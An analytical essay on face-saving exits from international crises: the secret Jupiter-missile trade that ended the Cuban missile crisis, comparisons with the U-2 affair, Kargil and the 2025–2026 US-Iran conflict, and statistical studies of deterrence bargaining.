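After the afternoon meeting, Kennedy took a few advisers into his office. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, suggested telling the Soviets privately that the Jupiters would leave Turkey once the crisis was over. The others agreed immediately, and also agreed to tell no one outside the room. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, would deliver the message to Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador.

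Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin met alone at the Justice Department at about a quarter to eight. The National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University that collects declassified records, has published Dobrynin's cable to Moscow beside the other participants' versions. According to the cable, Kennedy began with the U-2. He said the generals wanted to shoot back the next time, and that could start a chain reaction. He said the United States was determined to be rid of the bases and would bomb them in the extreme case. The Soviet Union would then surely retaliate somewhere in Europe, he said, and millions of Americans and Russians would die. He added, as if in passing, that some of the generals, and not only generals, were "itching for a fight".

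He then set out the public terms. Dobrynin asked, "And what about Turkey?"

Robert Kennedy answered that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty if the Jupiters were the only obstacle. The problem was "public discussion", he said, because NATO had formally approved the missiles and a sudden announcement would tear the alliance apart. Removing them would take four or five months. The president could say nothing about it in public, and only two or three other people in Washington knew. Robert Kennedy wanted an answer on Sunday, but he said this was "a request, and not an ultimatum". Dobrynin replied that the Soviet government would of course not accept an ultimatum, and it was good that the Americans realized this.

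Robert Kennedy's published account, *Thirteen Days* (1969), is much tougher. He tells Dobrynin that there could be no quid pro quo, only that the president had long wanted the Jupiters gone and that they would probably be gone soon after the crisis. This was the standard version for twenty years, until Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted at a conference in Moscow in January 1989 that he had edited the book. He said that the diary behind it had been "very explicit" that the Jupiters were part of the deal, and that he had taken that out because the deal was still secret.

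Sorensen's admission and what both governments did next strongly support Dobrynin's cable, though an ambassador might have made a conversation sound better for his superiors. In both accounts, Robert Kennedy never offered a public trade.

The archives leave some doubt about why Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, about restless generals. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, the political scientists who first published Dobrynin's cable in English, conclude that Kennedy was asking for help. They argue that a government relying on threats would hardly say it expected terrible retaliation, since that makes its threats less believable. Bernstein, who wrote before the cable came out, thought Kennedy may have exaggerated the pressure on his brother to frighten the Soviets.

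Both could be right. A warning that events may escape the president's control is frightening even if the president dreads war, and it is easier on the listener's pride than a direct threat. Khrushchev could tell himself that he was yielding to a shared danger rather than to Kennedy. In his memoirs he went further, describing Kennedy as begging for his help and fearing a military coup. Rusk dismissed the idea of a coup as absurd, but the story was useful to Khrushchev because it let him claim to have rescued Kennedy from his own generals.

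### The letter that Robert Kennedy handed back

On Sunday 28 October Khrushchev announced over Moscow radio that he had ordered the missiles dismantled and shipped home. In this public message, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy, October 28, 1962* (Khrushchev, 1962), he thanked Kennedy for his "sense of proportion". He wrote a second letter that day, for Kennedy alone.

That private letter, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (Khrushchev, 1962), repeated what Robert Kennedy had told Dobrynin about the missiles in Turkey, including the timetable of four or five months and the need for confidentiality. Khrushchev wrote that he understood the "delicacy" of the matter for Kennedy. Like any careful party to an oral agreement, he wrote down the terms and sent them to the other side.

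Dobrynin gave the letter to Robert Kennedy on Monday, and Kennedy returned it on Tuesday. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) quotes Robert Kennedy's explanation to Dobrynin that the United States would keep its promise "even if it is given in this oral form", but that a letter like this might surface one day and do "irreparable harm to my political career".

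In another cable, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin* (Dobrynin, 1962), the ambassador reported that Robert Kennedy had nevertheless confirmed an "understanding" about the Turkish bases. The United States would carry it out in the time already indicated, but without mentioning any connection with Cuba. On the same day, 30 October, Robert Kennedy wrote Rusk a secret memorandum about the Saturday meeting, saying he had told Dobrynin that "no deal of this kind could be made". Within three days of the meeting, the American government's files therefore contained a false account of the settlement, which would have misled any historian who had only those files.

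### Who needed which part

The non-invasion pledge helped Khrushchev save face. He had justified the missiles as protection for Cuba, so he could present the pledge to Soviet citizens, foreign communists and neutral governments as what he had wanted all along. Kennedy gave up little by making it. Rusk told the ExComm that the United States had already promised as much by signing the United Nations Charter and the Rio treaty, the defence pact of the American states.

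Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba was also loose. It depended on United Nations supervision, but Castro refused to let inspectors in, so the Soviets never met the condition. On 27 October the State Department told its Latin American posts that the United States could set the pledge aside if Cuba's violations of accepted norms became flagrant. An American paper of 25 October had suggested offering Castro assurances about his regime "regardless of whether we intended to carry them out". That proposal was for a separate approach to Cuba, not the pledge to Khrushchev, but it shows that a government could reasonably fear a trap. Still, the pledge held in the sense that neither Kennedy nor Johnson invaded Cuba.

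Keeping the Jupiter trade secret protected Kennedy at least as much as it protected NATO. It spared him the charge, nine days before congressional elections, of having given up an ally's weapons to satisfy Khrushchev. It also spared NATO a public quarrel, although Bernstein's survey of the allies suggests that this might have been smaller than Bundy feared. West Germany, Britain and probably the Netherlands would have disliked an open trade. Norway, Denmark, Belgium, Greece, Italy and Canada would probably have welcomed one, and one Greek official said privately that compromise was the only way out.

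The promise to remove the Jupiters was meant to save face for Khrushchev, but only with a small part of his audience. Sorensen recalled Kennedy's reasoning that it would help Khrushchev to be able to tell his colleagues on the Presidium, the small group of men who ran the Soviet Union, that the missiles were coming out of Turkey. The deal was possible because the two leaders answered to such different audiences. The people who could remove Khrushchev were few enough that he could tell them the secret. Kennedy answered to Congress, the voters and fourteen allies, and he couldn't tell some of them without the others finding out.

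Secrecy made the promise harder to enforce, and Moscow bore the risk because it had to remove its missiles months before Washington removed any. Khrushchev could have punished a broken promise by publishing the deal, which would have badly hurt both Kennedys. Washington could also punish disclosure. Bundy recalled that Robert Kennedy had instructions to warn that any Soviet mention of the assurance would cancel it. The promise was also easy to check, because within a few months Moscow could see whether the missiles were still in Turkey.

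### Did the trade make Khrushchev retreat?

Once the deal came out, it was tempting to conclude that Khrushchev withdrew because Kennedy had paid him to. The timing makes this doubtful.

On 26 October Khrushchev was ready to settle for a promise about Cuba alone, and Soviet records suggest that he had reached this position even earlier. *One Hell of a Gamble* (1997), by the historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, draws on Soviet archives and describes him telling the Presidium on 25 October that he was prepared to remove the missiles in return for a pledge not to invade. The surviving notes of the meeting support this account. On 28 October he gathered his colleagues at a country house outside Moscow and reminded them of Brest-Litovsk, the humiliating peace that Lenin signed with Germany in 1918 to save the revolution. According to Fursenko and Naftali, he had already decided to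 accept Kennedy's public terms when Dobrynin's report reached the meeting.

In his memoirs, Khrushchev wrote that Kennedy had promised to remove the missiles from Turkey and Italy, but he called the promise "symbolic" because the weapons were obsolete.

There is still a reasonable case that the offer mattered. A leader who has decided to retreat can spend days haggling over how to do it, and on that Sunday any delay risked another dead pilot and an American air strike. Khrushchev had publicly demanded the removal of the missiles in Turkey the day before. Without Robert Kennedy's offer, he would have had to explain to his colleagues why he was dropping that demand for nothing. Dobrynin's report arrived before the reply to Kennedy went out, and Khrushchev cared enough about the offer to ask for it in writing the same day. Lebow and Stein conclude that threats combined with an incentive succeeded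 "where compellence alone might have failed".

However, Dobrynin's report to Moscow contained a deadline as well as the offer to remove the Jupiters. He warned that the Americans might bomb within days and said that the president's brother was more upset than he had ever seen him. If the report hurried the Presidium, nobody can say whether the offer or the threat did so. Most likely, Khrushchev had already chosen to retreat, and the trade made the retreat faster and easier to defend among his colleagues. The evidence that he would have stood firm without it is weak.

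More documents would probably not settle the matter, because it depends on what would have happened if Robert Kennedy had brought the deadline without the offer. The records do disprove the claims that President Kennedy won by refusing to bargain and that a rival will never act on an unwritten promise. They cannot show how often a private concession ends a crisis, or whether it would work between governments with less to fear than these two.

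### If Khrushchev had refused

Historians also do not know what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had insisted on a public trade. Some evidence suggests he would have attacked. On Saturday night he called up 24 air reserve squadrons, partly to prepare for an invasion and partly to frighten the Soviets. He warned the West German and French leaders that the crisis was likely to enter "a progressively military phase" if no satisfactory answer came within 48 hours. Several aides later wrote that an attack was close, though they may have wanted to show how tough he had been.

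Other evidence suggests President Kennedy would have found a way to avoid one. That afternoon he said he would rather tighten the blockade than force a trade on the Turks and NATO. According to the minutes of the late meeting, Robert Kennedy summed up the plan as waiting one more day before deciding on "accepting" the Soviet offer. Bernstein noticed that he did not say "rejecting". Most of the advisers in the room did not know that Robert Kennedy had just met Dobrynin, and they went on debating a trade he had already offered in private.

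In 1987 Rusk disclosed that Kennedy had also prepared a way to accept a public trade. Rusk said that on Saturday night the president had him telephone Andrew Cordier, a former senior United Nations official then at Columbia University, and dictate a statement for U Thant, the acting secretary-general. The statement proposed that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba and the United States remove the Jupiters from Turkey. Cordier was to give it to U Thant only on a further signal from Washington. Washington never sent the signal because of Khrushchev's broadcast the next morning.

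Kennedy had designed this off-ramp for himself. He would have accepted the terms Khrushchev had demanded on Saturday, but in response to an appeal from the United Nations. He could have told the American public that he had listened to the world's peacemaker, and told the Turks that the idea was not his.

How much the plan reveals depends on how far one trusts Rusk, who was describing a telephone call from twenty-five years earlier. His account fits Kennedy's arguments on the tape and the State Department's earlier idea of United Nations control over both sets of bases. But preparing a statement did not commit Kennedy to using it. He also prepared for an invasion that same night, and he may not have known whether he would choose that or a public trade.

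### Getting the Jupiters out

The Soviet Union could order its missiles home, but the United States had to persuade Turkey and Italy to give up weapons they had been proud to accept, without telling them that Kennedy had traded the missiles away. Khrushchev's demand had concerned Turkey, but Washington could not easily call the Jupiters there obsolete and leave thirty of them in Italy. In *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Burr and Nuti use declassified cables to follow this second negotiation, in which American diplomats had to help both allies save face.

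US officials told Italy and Turkey that Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean would do the same job as the Jupiter missiles, but better. The officials agreed to say "replace" and avoid "withdrawal". They also agreed not to mention the 1 April deadline for starting the removals, because one of them feared that a precise date would make people suspect a deal.

The Turkish defence minister told McNamara that losing the missiles would leave his country in a condition of "aloneness". Turkey asked for Turkish crews on the submarines, but the Americans refused. Washington offered early delivery of fighter-bombers only once it was clear that Turkey would agree to dismantle the Jupiters. Italy was more willing, though its president, Antonio Segni, complained that he had risked his political life to bring the missiles in.

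Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, spoke to Italian leaders in January 1963 and reported that almost all of them doubted the official explanation and suspected an American agreement with the Russians. The prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, asked Kennedy and McNamara directly whether there was one, and both denied it. Several NATO governments learned from the newspapers that the missiles were leaving.

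The last Jupiter in Turkey came down on 24 April 1963, almost six months after Robert Kennedy had said that removing the missiles would take four or five months. Kennedy kept his promise even though no written agreement bound him to it.

### The denials

According to Burr and Nuti, nine Americans knew about the deal: the two Kennedys, Bundy, Rusk, McNamara, Thompson, Ball, Sorensen and Roswell Gilpatric, McNamara's deputy. Lyndon Johnson did not know, though he would have inherited the promise if President Kennedy had died that winter. The others would presumably have told him, but no document required them to.

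Kennedy began misleading people about the trade within hours of Khrushchev's broadcast. He telephoned the three living former presidents, and the White House taping system recorded him telling Truman, about the Soviet demand on Turkey, "We rejected that". Rusk's State Department authorized its ambassadors to assure other governments that there had been no deal on Turkey. McNamara told a congressional committee in 1963 that there had been "absolutely no deal".

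Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, suffered for openly recommending what Kennedy did in secret. In December 1962 the *Saturday Evening Post* published an inside account of the crisis by two journalists close to the president. They quoted Rusk as saying, "We're eyeball to eyeball, and I think the other fellow just blinked." They also quoted an unnamed official as saying that Stevenson had wanted "a Munich", because he had favoured trading bases. The National Security Archive cites the historian Gregg Herken's finding that the official was Kennedy, who had pencilled the line into a draft of the article.

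The survivors kept the secret into the late 1980s. In a 1988 book, Bundy described the assurance to Dobrynin but still avoided calling it a bargain. Sorensen made the first full admission in Moscow the following year.

Peter Kornbluh, a Cuba specialist at the Archive, argues that the silence about the trade hid the real lessons of the crisis behind a myth of presidential toughness. Other critics go further and say later leaders learned from the myth that an enemy backs down if a president is firm enough. Johnson is the obvious test case. He had seen the sense in a trade, was never told that one had taken place, and became president thirteen months later, so he could plausibly have concluded that firmness alone had worked. But the evidence that officials lied is much stronger than the evidence that the lie caused any particular later decision. To show that it did, a historian would need records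 of Johnson or a successor reasoning from the false account of the crisis when he might otherwise have compromised.

### What Khrushchev lost

Khrushchev did rather well, judging by what changed on the ground. He started with no assurance about Cuba and with American missiles next door in Turkey. By the following spring he had the assurance and the missiles were gone. The side that began the crisis ended it with more than it had before, and by that rough test the settlement looks uncomfortably like a reward.

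Few people saw it that way. Castro learned of the withdrawal from the news and was furious that nobody had consulted him. China's leaders accused Khrushchev of adventurism for sending the missiles and of capitulation for withdrawing them. When his colleagues removed him in October 1964, Cuba was one of their complaints, although failures in agriculture and his constant reorganizations probably mattered more.

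Much of this damage came from the secrecy Kennedy had insisted on. Khrushchev could not answer Chinese criticism by pointing to the removal of the Jupiters from Turkey. In public he could show only the non-invasion pledge, which Castro saw as a promise made without consulting him by the government that had sponsored the Bay of Pigs landing in 1961. The secrecy limited the moral hazard, but it also made Khrushchev look beaten.

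Kennedy seems to have understood the danger of this. According to *Thirteen Days*, he told his officials not to claim victory, yet he helped with the *Saturday Evening Post* article. On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University in Washington, he said that nuclear powers must avoid confrontations that bring an adversary to "a choice of either a humiliating retreat or a nuclear war". This resembles Liddell Hart's advice, but Kennedy said it after the crisis, so it cannot prove that the advice guided him during it. Most of his listeners would have assumed that Khrushchev had faced that choice the previous October and chosen the humiliating retreat.

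## Other crises: off-ramps taken, refused and improvised

In 1962 Kennedy gave Khrushchev a private way out and kept another ready for himself. Four other crises raise the same questions about who was cornered, who built the off-ramp, what it contained, and whether anyone used it. Most of the leaders involved were stuck but not cornered in the strict sense.

| Crisis | Who needed a way out | Who built it | What it contained | What happened |
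|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 affair, 1960 | Eisenhower | Khrushchev | An excuse that the president had not known | Eisenhower declined it |
| Kargil, 1999 | Sharif of Pakistan | Clinton and Sharif | A meeting and a vague promise about Kashmir | Sharif used it and lost power three months later |
| Al Udeid, 2025 | Iran and the United States | Iran, with Qatar's help | A missile strike with advance warning | Both used it, and the truce lasted eight months |
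| US–Iran war, 2026 | Both, for different reasons | Pakistan, later Qatar | Truces and an interim memorandum | Both used them, then fought again |

Four cases are too few to give a success rate, and these four are a poor sample because people remember crises that nearly ended in disaster and forget the ones in which a government quietly dropped a demand. The leaders' motives are also mostly guesswork. Robert Kennedy's edited memoir misled historians of the Cuban missile crisis for twenty years, and the war of 2026 is too recent for memoirs.

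### The excuse Eisenhower declined

On 1 May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over the Urals. President Eisenhower was due to meet Khrushchev at a summit in Paris two weeks later. American officials assumed the pilot was dead and announced that a weather aircraft had strayed off course. Khrushchev let them commit themselves to this story, then revealed on 7 May that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was alive and in Soviet custody.

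In the same speech, Khrushchev said he was willing to believe that President Eisenhower had known nothing about the flight. If Eisenhower blamed his intelligence services, Khrushchev could keep dealing with a man he had praised since visiting America the year before, and the summit could go ahead.

At first the administration seemed to accept. The State Department admitted the flight but said nobody in Washington had authorised it. Two days later it said the president had approved the programme, and on 11 May Eisenhower defended the flights to reporters.

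One can only infer Eisenhower's reasons, but the excuse implied that a subordinate could send a plane deep into the Soviet Union without the president's knowledge, at a time when either side might mistake an aircraft for the start of an attack. His critics already said that he left too much to his staff, so an excuse meant to save his face would also have hurt his reputation.

In Paris, Khrushchev demanded an apology and punishment for those responsible. Eisenhower said the flights had stopped and would not resume, but he would not apologise, and the summit collapsed. By then Khrushchev probably needed a way out as well, because Eisenhower's admission had embarrassed him in front of colleagues who had never trusted the Americans. The original offer may also have been partly bait. Khrushchev had just caught Washington in a lie by hiding the pilot's capture, and the Americans had reason to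 wonder what else he was holding back to expose another.

### Sharif in Washington

In May 1999 India discovered armed men holding mountaintops near Kargil, on its side of the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. Pakistan called them Kashmiri fighters, but many were Pakistani soldiers. India attacked the heights with infantry, artillery and aircraft while keeping its forces on its own side of the line. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons the year before.

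By early July India was retaking the peaks, and Pakistan had almost no foreign support. Nawaz Sharif, the prime minister, could not easily order a retreat, because that would have meant admitting the men were his and angering the army that had sent them. He asked to see President Clinton, who told him to come only if he was ready to withdraw. They met in Washington on 4 July.

Bruce Riedel, the White House official who took notes, later published an account of the meeting. Sharif wanted American mediation over Kashmir, which India had always rejected. Clinton refused to reward the incursion by agreeing to mediate, and he had a statement ready that would blame Pakistan if the talks failed. Sharif did get a sentence in the joint statement saying that, once Pakistan had restored the Line of Control, Clinton would take a "personal interest" in encouraging the two countries to resume their own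 talks.

This was so little that India could tolerate it, but it gave Sharif something to show for the trip. Pakistan had disguised the incursion by falsely claiming that the fighters were Kashmiris, and the same claim allowed it to appeal to them to come down instead of ordering its soldiers to retreat. The fighting ended that month.

In October the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, overthrew Sharif. The immediate cause was Sharif's attempt to dismiss him, but the two men had been quarrelling over who was to blame for Kargil. Clinton's sentence may have helped Sharif with the newspapers, but it did not protect him from his generals. Riedel's account comes from the American side, which had an interest in making the meeting look decisive. India was winning on the ground, and Pakistan might have had to withdraw within weeks even without the meeting.

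### Fourteen missiles at Al Udeid

In June 2025, during a twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, American bombers struck Iran's nuclear sites. Iran's leaders could hardly avoid retaliating, but a strike that killed Americans would probably have brought a much larger attack.

On 23 June Iran fired fourteen missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East, after giving advance warning. It said it had fired as many missiles as the Americans had dropped bombs. The missiles killed nobody. President Trump thanked Iran for the warning and, the same evening, announced a ceasefire between Israel and Iran that Qatar had helped to mediate.

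Iran could tell its public that it had retaliated in equal measure, and Trump had no dead soldiers to avenge. Through the number of missiles and the warning, Iran signaled to Washington that it considered the matter settled. Both governments may have already wanted to stop, in which case the strike only made stopping easier. The outcome also depended on luck, since a single missile hitting a barracks could have led to war.

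The ceasefire did not resolve the dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. It held until 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked again. When Iranian leaders later had to judge an American offer, they had a recent example of a truce that ended in another attack.

### A truce at Pakistan's request

According to Goel's *Trump says Iran war is 'effectively over'* (2026), the new war began with nearly 900 air strikes, which killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and dozens of officials. Iran fired on Israel and American bases, and attacked shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for most of the Persian Gulf's oil. Trump demanded unconditional surrender. On 21 March he gave Iran 48 hours to reopen the strait or lose its energy infrastructure. He then postponed the attack by five days and later by ten more, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026).

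On 7 April Trump warned that "a whole civilization will die tonight" if Iran did not meet his deadline. Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, publicly asked him to extend it by two weeks and asked Iran to open the Strait of Hormuz for the same period as "a goodwill gesture". Trump agreed less than two hours before the deadline.

Both governments presented the truce as a favour to Pakistan, in statements that NDTV's *Trump Announces 2-Week Ceasefire With Iran* prints in full. Trump wrote that Pakistan's leaders had "requested that I hold off the destructive force". Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, said Iran was acting "in response to the brotherly request of PM Sharif". Neither man had to say he was giving way to the other. The *Financial Times* reported that Washington had itself pushed Pakistan to broker a truce, so Trump may have been granting a request his own government had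 solicited, much as Kennedy had planned to do through the United Nations.

The two sides stated different terms. Trump required the "complete, immediate, and safe opening" of the strait, while Araghchi offered passage "via coordination with Iran's Armed Forces" and subject to "technical limitations". Trump called Iran's ten-point plan a workable basis for negotiation, but Iran's security council said the talks would proceed solely on its principles. Iranian state television went further and announced a "humiliating retreat" by Trump, as Geo News' *Trump pauses Iran strikes, agrees to two-week ceasefire after Pakistan's intervention* (2026) reported. Such boasting can ruin a face-saving deal, but Trump had also claimed victory, saying he had "already met and exceeded all Military objectives", and he let the truce stand.

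Talks in Pakistan ended on 12 April without agreement on Iran's uranium or the strait, and the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports. Trump extended the ceasefire anyway. On 1 May he rejected an Iranian proposal to end the conflict, but told Congress that hostilities had "terminated".

### The memorandum and its collapse

In June the two sides started shooting again after the United States accused Iran of downing an army helicopter. Trump scheduled further strikes, then cancelled them, this time crediting Pakistan and the Gulf states, according to Pakistan Today's *Trump Halts Iran Strikes After Pakistan-Led Talks* (2026). On 17 June the two governments signed a fourteen-point memorandum.

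The deal was the fullest off-ramp of the war. The United States ended the blockade and waived many oil sanctions, and Iran reopened the strait. The two sides left the harder questions, including Iran's nuclear programme, to sixty days of talks. Trump could point to falling petrol prices if oil began to flow. Ya Libnan's *Trump veers toward exit in Iran war but risks loom* (2026) noted that the deal fell short of many of his original war aims and exposed him to attack from hawks in his own party.

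The weakest part of the US-Iran MOU was its provision on the Strait of Hormuz. According to ABC News' *How the US-Iran ceasefire and MOU broke down* (2026), the text obliged Iran only to use "its best efforts" to provide safe passage. Vague wording had served Nawaz Sharif well in 1999 because Pakistan only had to withdraw to end the crisis. But ships use the strait every day, and each voyage could expose a disagreement between the two sides about what the text required.

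For a few weeks Iran and the United States contained their disagreements through a rough form of staged retaliation. Iran would hit a commercial ship, the United States would answer with limited strikes, and Iran would fire at an American ally in the Gulf. But unlike the exchange at Al Udeid, these had no agreed last move. After attacks on three ships on 7 July, American forces struck on two consecutive nights and hit 90 targets on the second. Trump declared the ceasefire "over" and called the Iranians "scum". On 13 July he reinstated the blockade.

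The Straits Times' *Trump wants to leave the Iran war behind. That won't happen soon* (2026) described Trump's remaining choices as limited and mostly bad. On 2 August he called off another planned assault, again citing requests from countries in the region. The memorandum expired later that month without a permanent agreement.

### Who goes first

In late September, American and Iranian negotiators in New York discussed reopening the Strait of Hormuz in exchange for an end to the blockade. According to *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026), a Reuters report carried by MarineLink, neither side wanted to give up its leverage first. The report's sources also worried that a deal might not last, since Trump would be accepting a second temporary fix after the first had collapsed. A Hindustan Times editorial on the talks, *Narrow off-ramp for US at UNGA*, urged Washington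 to take the opening even though it was "narrow and slippery".

A later Qatari plan tried to solve the sequencing problem by doing almost everything at once. On the first day, the United States would lift the blockade and release some frozen Iranian funds, while Iran would admit United Nations inspectors to the bombed nuclear sites. On the second day, the strait would reopen. *Trump says no Iran deal* (Croucher, 2026) attributes these details to *Axios*. Each side would be exposed for only about a day, so a broken promise would do less harm than under a longer schedule. But the plan could not protect Iran if it were attacked again a year later.

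By then Trump was talking about leaving without an agreement. In October he asked reporters, "Do we want to finish it off or just want to let it wither?" On 19 October he told a rally, "We could leave right now." His party lost both houses of Congress on 3 November, and he and Vice President Vance acknowledged that the war had contributed. On 9 November he called the war "militarily, effectively over", and three days later he wrote that the United States did not need a deal.

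Trump's position kept changing. On 22 November he told Fox News he was inclined to resume strikes after the New Year if talks failed, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump inclined to resume Iran strikes after New Year if no deal*. On 1 December he said he was not looking for an agreement "in any way, shape or form". As of 2 December the blockade remained in force, Qatar said communications were continuing, and Trump had put off a decision on further action until January. A Congress under Democratic control was due to convene on 3 January, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January*.

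### Leaving without a deal

The United States had overwhelming military superiority in this war, but President Trump needed Iran's help to leave it. Although he could stop bombing at any time, he could not make a withdrawal look like success if Iran kept attacking tankers afterward. This differs from the usual assumption in discussions of golden bridges, which is that the strong side builds the bridge and the weak side crosses it.

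Iran had reasons to withhold that help. In *The Swiss Cheese Solution*, Trita Parsi of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote of Iran's "disinterest in giving" Trump "an ego-soothing exit ramp". Parsi expected Trump to declare victory and leave without Iran's signature. The blockade and sanctions would remain on paper, but Trump would quietly reduce enforcement to a level that let Washington claim they still existed and that Iran would not fight over.

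Walking away without a deal would appeal to Trump because it would avoid a document that publicized the war's failure. But Parsi said in a KCLU interview, *Trump says the US doesn't need a deal with Iran* (2026), that if the blockade stays, "there's no real walk away", because a blockade is an act of war and would drag Trump back in.

This was a forecast, and American policy that autumn mostly moved in the opposite direction. On 7 November the military set up a task force to tighten the blockade, and on 26 November an American aircraft disabled a cargo ship that was trying to get through it. The American Conservative's *Trump’s ‘Stab-in-the-Back’ Exit From Iran* took up Parsi's idea but conceded that the military build-up looked like the opposite of leaving.

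The magazine suggested another exit, in which Congress cuts off money for the war and Trump blames the Democrats for losing it. He had already said that they could turn a "total win" into "a loss". He would not have to ask Iran for anything, but Congress would have to act first, and Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center pointed out that the administration could use loopholes to keep fighting. Trump would also still need the shooting in the Gulf to stop, even if he had an excuse at home.

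Michael Brendan Dougherty wanted Washington to avoid ultimatums and let Oman or another third party arrange side deals. Dougherty (2026) argued in *A Way Out Of a Mess* that a public commitment to stop all Iranian uranium enrichment by force would let Iran choose when to make the president fight another war or back down. This is Fearon's tied-hands problem in a case where the opponent controls the timing.

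Iran's ability to withhold an exit was limited, because holding the strait was damaging its economy and its control there had weakened. Iranian consumer prices in October were 88.7 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to IBTimes UK's *'Nobody Else Can Export Oil Either'*. Gulf producers were exporting about 80 per cent of their pre-war volume, much of it through the strait in convoys under American protection.

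That may make it more dangerous. On 1 December Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, Iran's chief negotiator, threatened oil shipments from the whole Gulf if the blockade continued, but said Iran did not intend to start a pre-emptive war. The German Marshall Fund commentary leaves open whether Iran's leaders believe they have no acceptable way back, and Ghalibaf's statement fits either answer. He may have been bargaining, or warning that Iran would soon prefer a gamble to slow economic ruin.

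### The devices and where they fail

A third party's request lets a leader stop without obeying his enemy. This worked in April 2026, even though Trump obviously also wanted to avoid widening the war. He cited such requests again in June and August, and each time the pause gave way to more fighting or to stalemate. Pakistan and the Gulf states could give him a reason to stop, but they could not settle who controlled the strait. Such requests may also become less effective with repeated use, because an opponent who has seen three attacks cancelled has less reason to fear a fourth threat.

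Ambiguous wording lets both governments describe the same settlement as a success. It worked for Pakistan's withdrawal but not for the Strait of Hormuz, where nobody had the authority to settle disputes about what the words meant.

Staged retaliation lets a government answer an attack without provoking another. It works only if the other side recognises that the retaliation is meant to end the exchange, as Washington did at Al Udeid, and is willing to leave it unanswered.

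Khrushchev's offer in 1960 was another type of off-ramp, disavowal, in which a leader blames someone else for the policy he is abandoning. Pakistan's false claim that independent fighters were responsible served the same purpose, and Trump might be able to blame a hostile Congress. Disavowal requires no concession from the opponent, but the leader must be willing to look as though he was not in control, which Eisenhower was unwilling to do.

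A leader can ease pressure without announcing it, which gives the other side some relief and, like the Jupiter trade, avoids a public concession. This is much easier to reverse than the Jupiter trade, because a navy that lets tankers through one week can stop them the next. Iran would therefore have reason to keep its own threat to shipping in reserve, and both sides would still be able to restart the war.

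Silence about attacks can also limit a fight that has not stopped, whatever the motive, because a president is under less pressure to answer an attack that voters have not heard about. The Russian press report *Трамп отказывается от сделки с Ираном, а Тегеран готовится прорвать блокаду США*, in Эксперт, relays an NBC account that the United States and Iran regularly exchanged limited strikes in October and November while the Trump administration tried not to publicise them. The account rests on unnamed sources, and the administration may simply have wanted to keep the war out of an election campaign.

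## Statistical studies of how disputes end and whether peace lasts

Political scientists have catalogued thousands of disputes between states, most of them less dramatic than Cuba or Kargil, so they can test whether leaving an opponent room to retreat usually works better than bullying him or giving way. The results are mixed. Flexible bargaining seems to help prevent attacks, and states that lose crises or wars tend to behave more aggressively afterwards, but peace has lasted longest where the winner dictated the terms.

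### Firm but flexible bargaining

The best-known statistical support for the golden bridge comes from crises in which an attacker threatens a weaker state and a third state, the defender, warns the attacker off. Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, studied 58 of these crises between 1885 and 1983. The attacker went on to use force in 24 of them.

Huth classed a defender's diplomacy as firm but flexible if it neither bullied nor conciliated the attacker. He also recorded whether the defender matched, exceeded or fell short of the attacker's military preparations. Using probit, a method that estimates how different factors change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, he found that firm but flexible diplomacy and matching the attacker's preparations contributed strongly to preventing an attack. So did forces that could deny the attacker a quick victory. Attacks were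 more likely if the defender had backed down or been intransigent in an earlier confrontation with the same attacker.

Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, reanalysed the same 58 crises. They objected that ordinary probit ignores how an attacker's choice depends on what he expects the defender to do, and they built that expectation into their model. Several of Huth's conclusions changed, including those about alliances, nuclear weapons and trade. His findings about bargaining held, and Signorino and Tarar explain them much as he did, arguing that matching moves and flexible diplomacy let the attacker back down without losing face. But their final model leaves out statistically insignificant factors, including whether the defender had bullied the attacker or forced major concessions from him in their last crisis. The reanalysis therefore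 supports leaving an opponent room in the present crisis, but not the idea that he attacks because of an old humiliation.

Taken literally, Signorino and Tarar's estimate implies that an attacker with a 97 per cent chance of attacking would have had less than a 1 per cent chance if the defender had bargained firmly but flexibly. A style of diplomacy is unlikely to have so large an effect. They estimated 21 quantities from only 58 crises, fewer than three crises for each. Their model gets 93 per cent of the outcomes right, but these are the same outcomes they used to build it.

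Flexible defenders may also differ from other defenders in ways that affect how disputes end. Leng (1993), in *Reciprocating Influence Strategies in Interstate Crisis Bargaining*, found that the states most likely to combine firmness with flexibility were democracies that were defending the status quo or had just changed it in their own favour. Their opponents might have held back for reasons other than this flexibility.

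Scholars disagree about how many of the 58 crises involved a real threat of attack. Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 deterrence successes. Lebow and Stein accepted only 10 of the cases as deterrence encounters and found at most two successes among them. They discarded most of the others because they saw too little evidence that both sides seriously meant to fight. If they were right, some flexible defenders have been credited with stopping attacks that nobody had planned. Fearon argues that their low count of successes doesn't show that threats fail, because discarding the bluffs leaves mainly challengers who were determined from the start.

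A newer and larger study suggests that restraint works best for a side that is visibly strong. In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) examined what they describe as all 300 international crises from 1963 to 2019. They looked at whether the challenged state responded with violence, and whether the challenger then used violence in return. A challenger that began without violence was less likely to set off an escalation if its strength and resolve were obvious. This fits Liddell Hart's full advice, which put staying strong ahead of helping the opponent save face.

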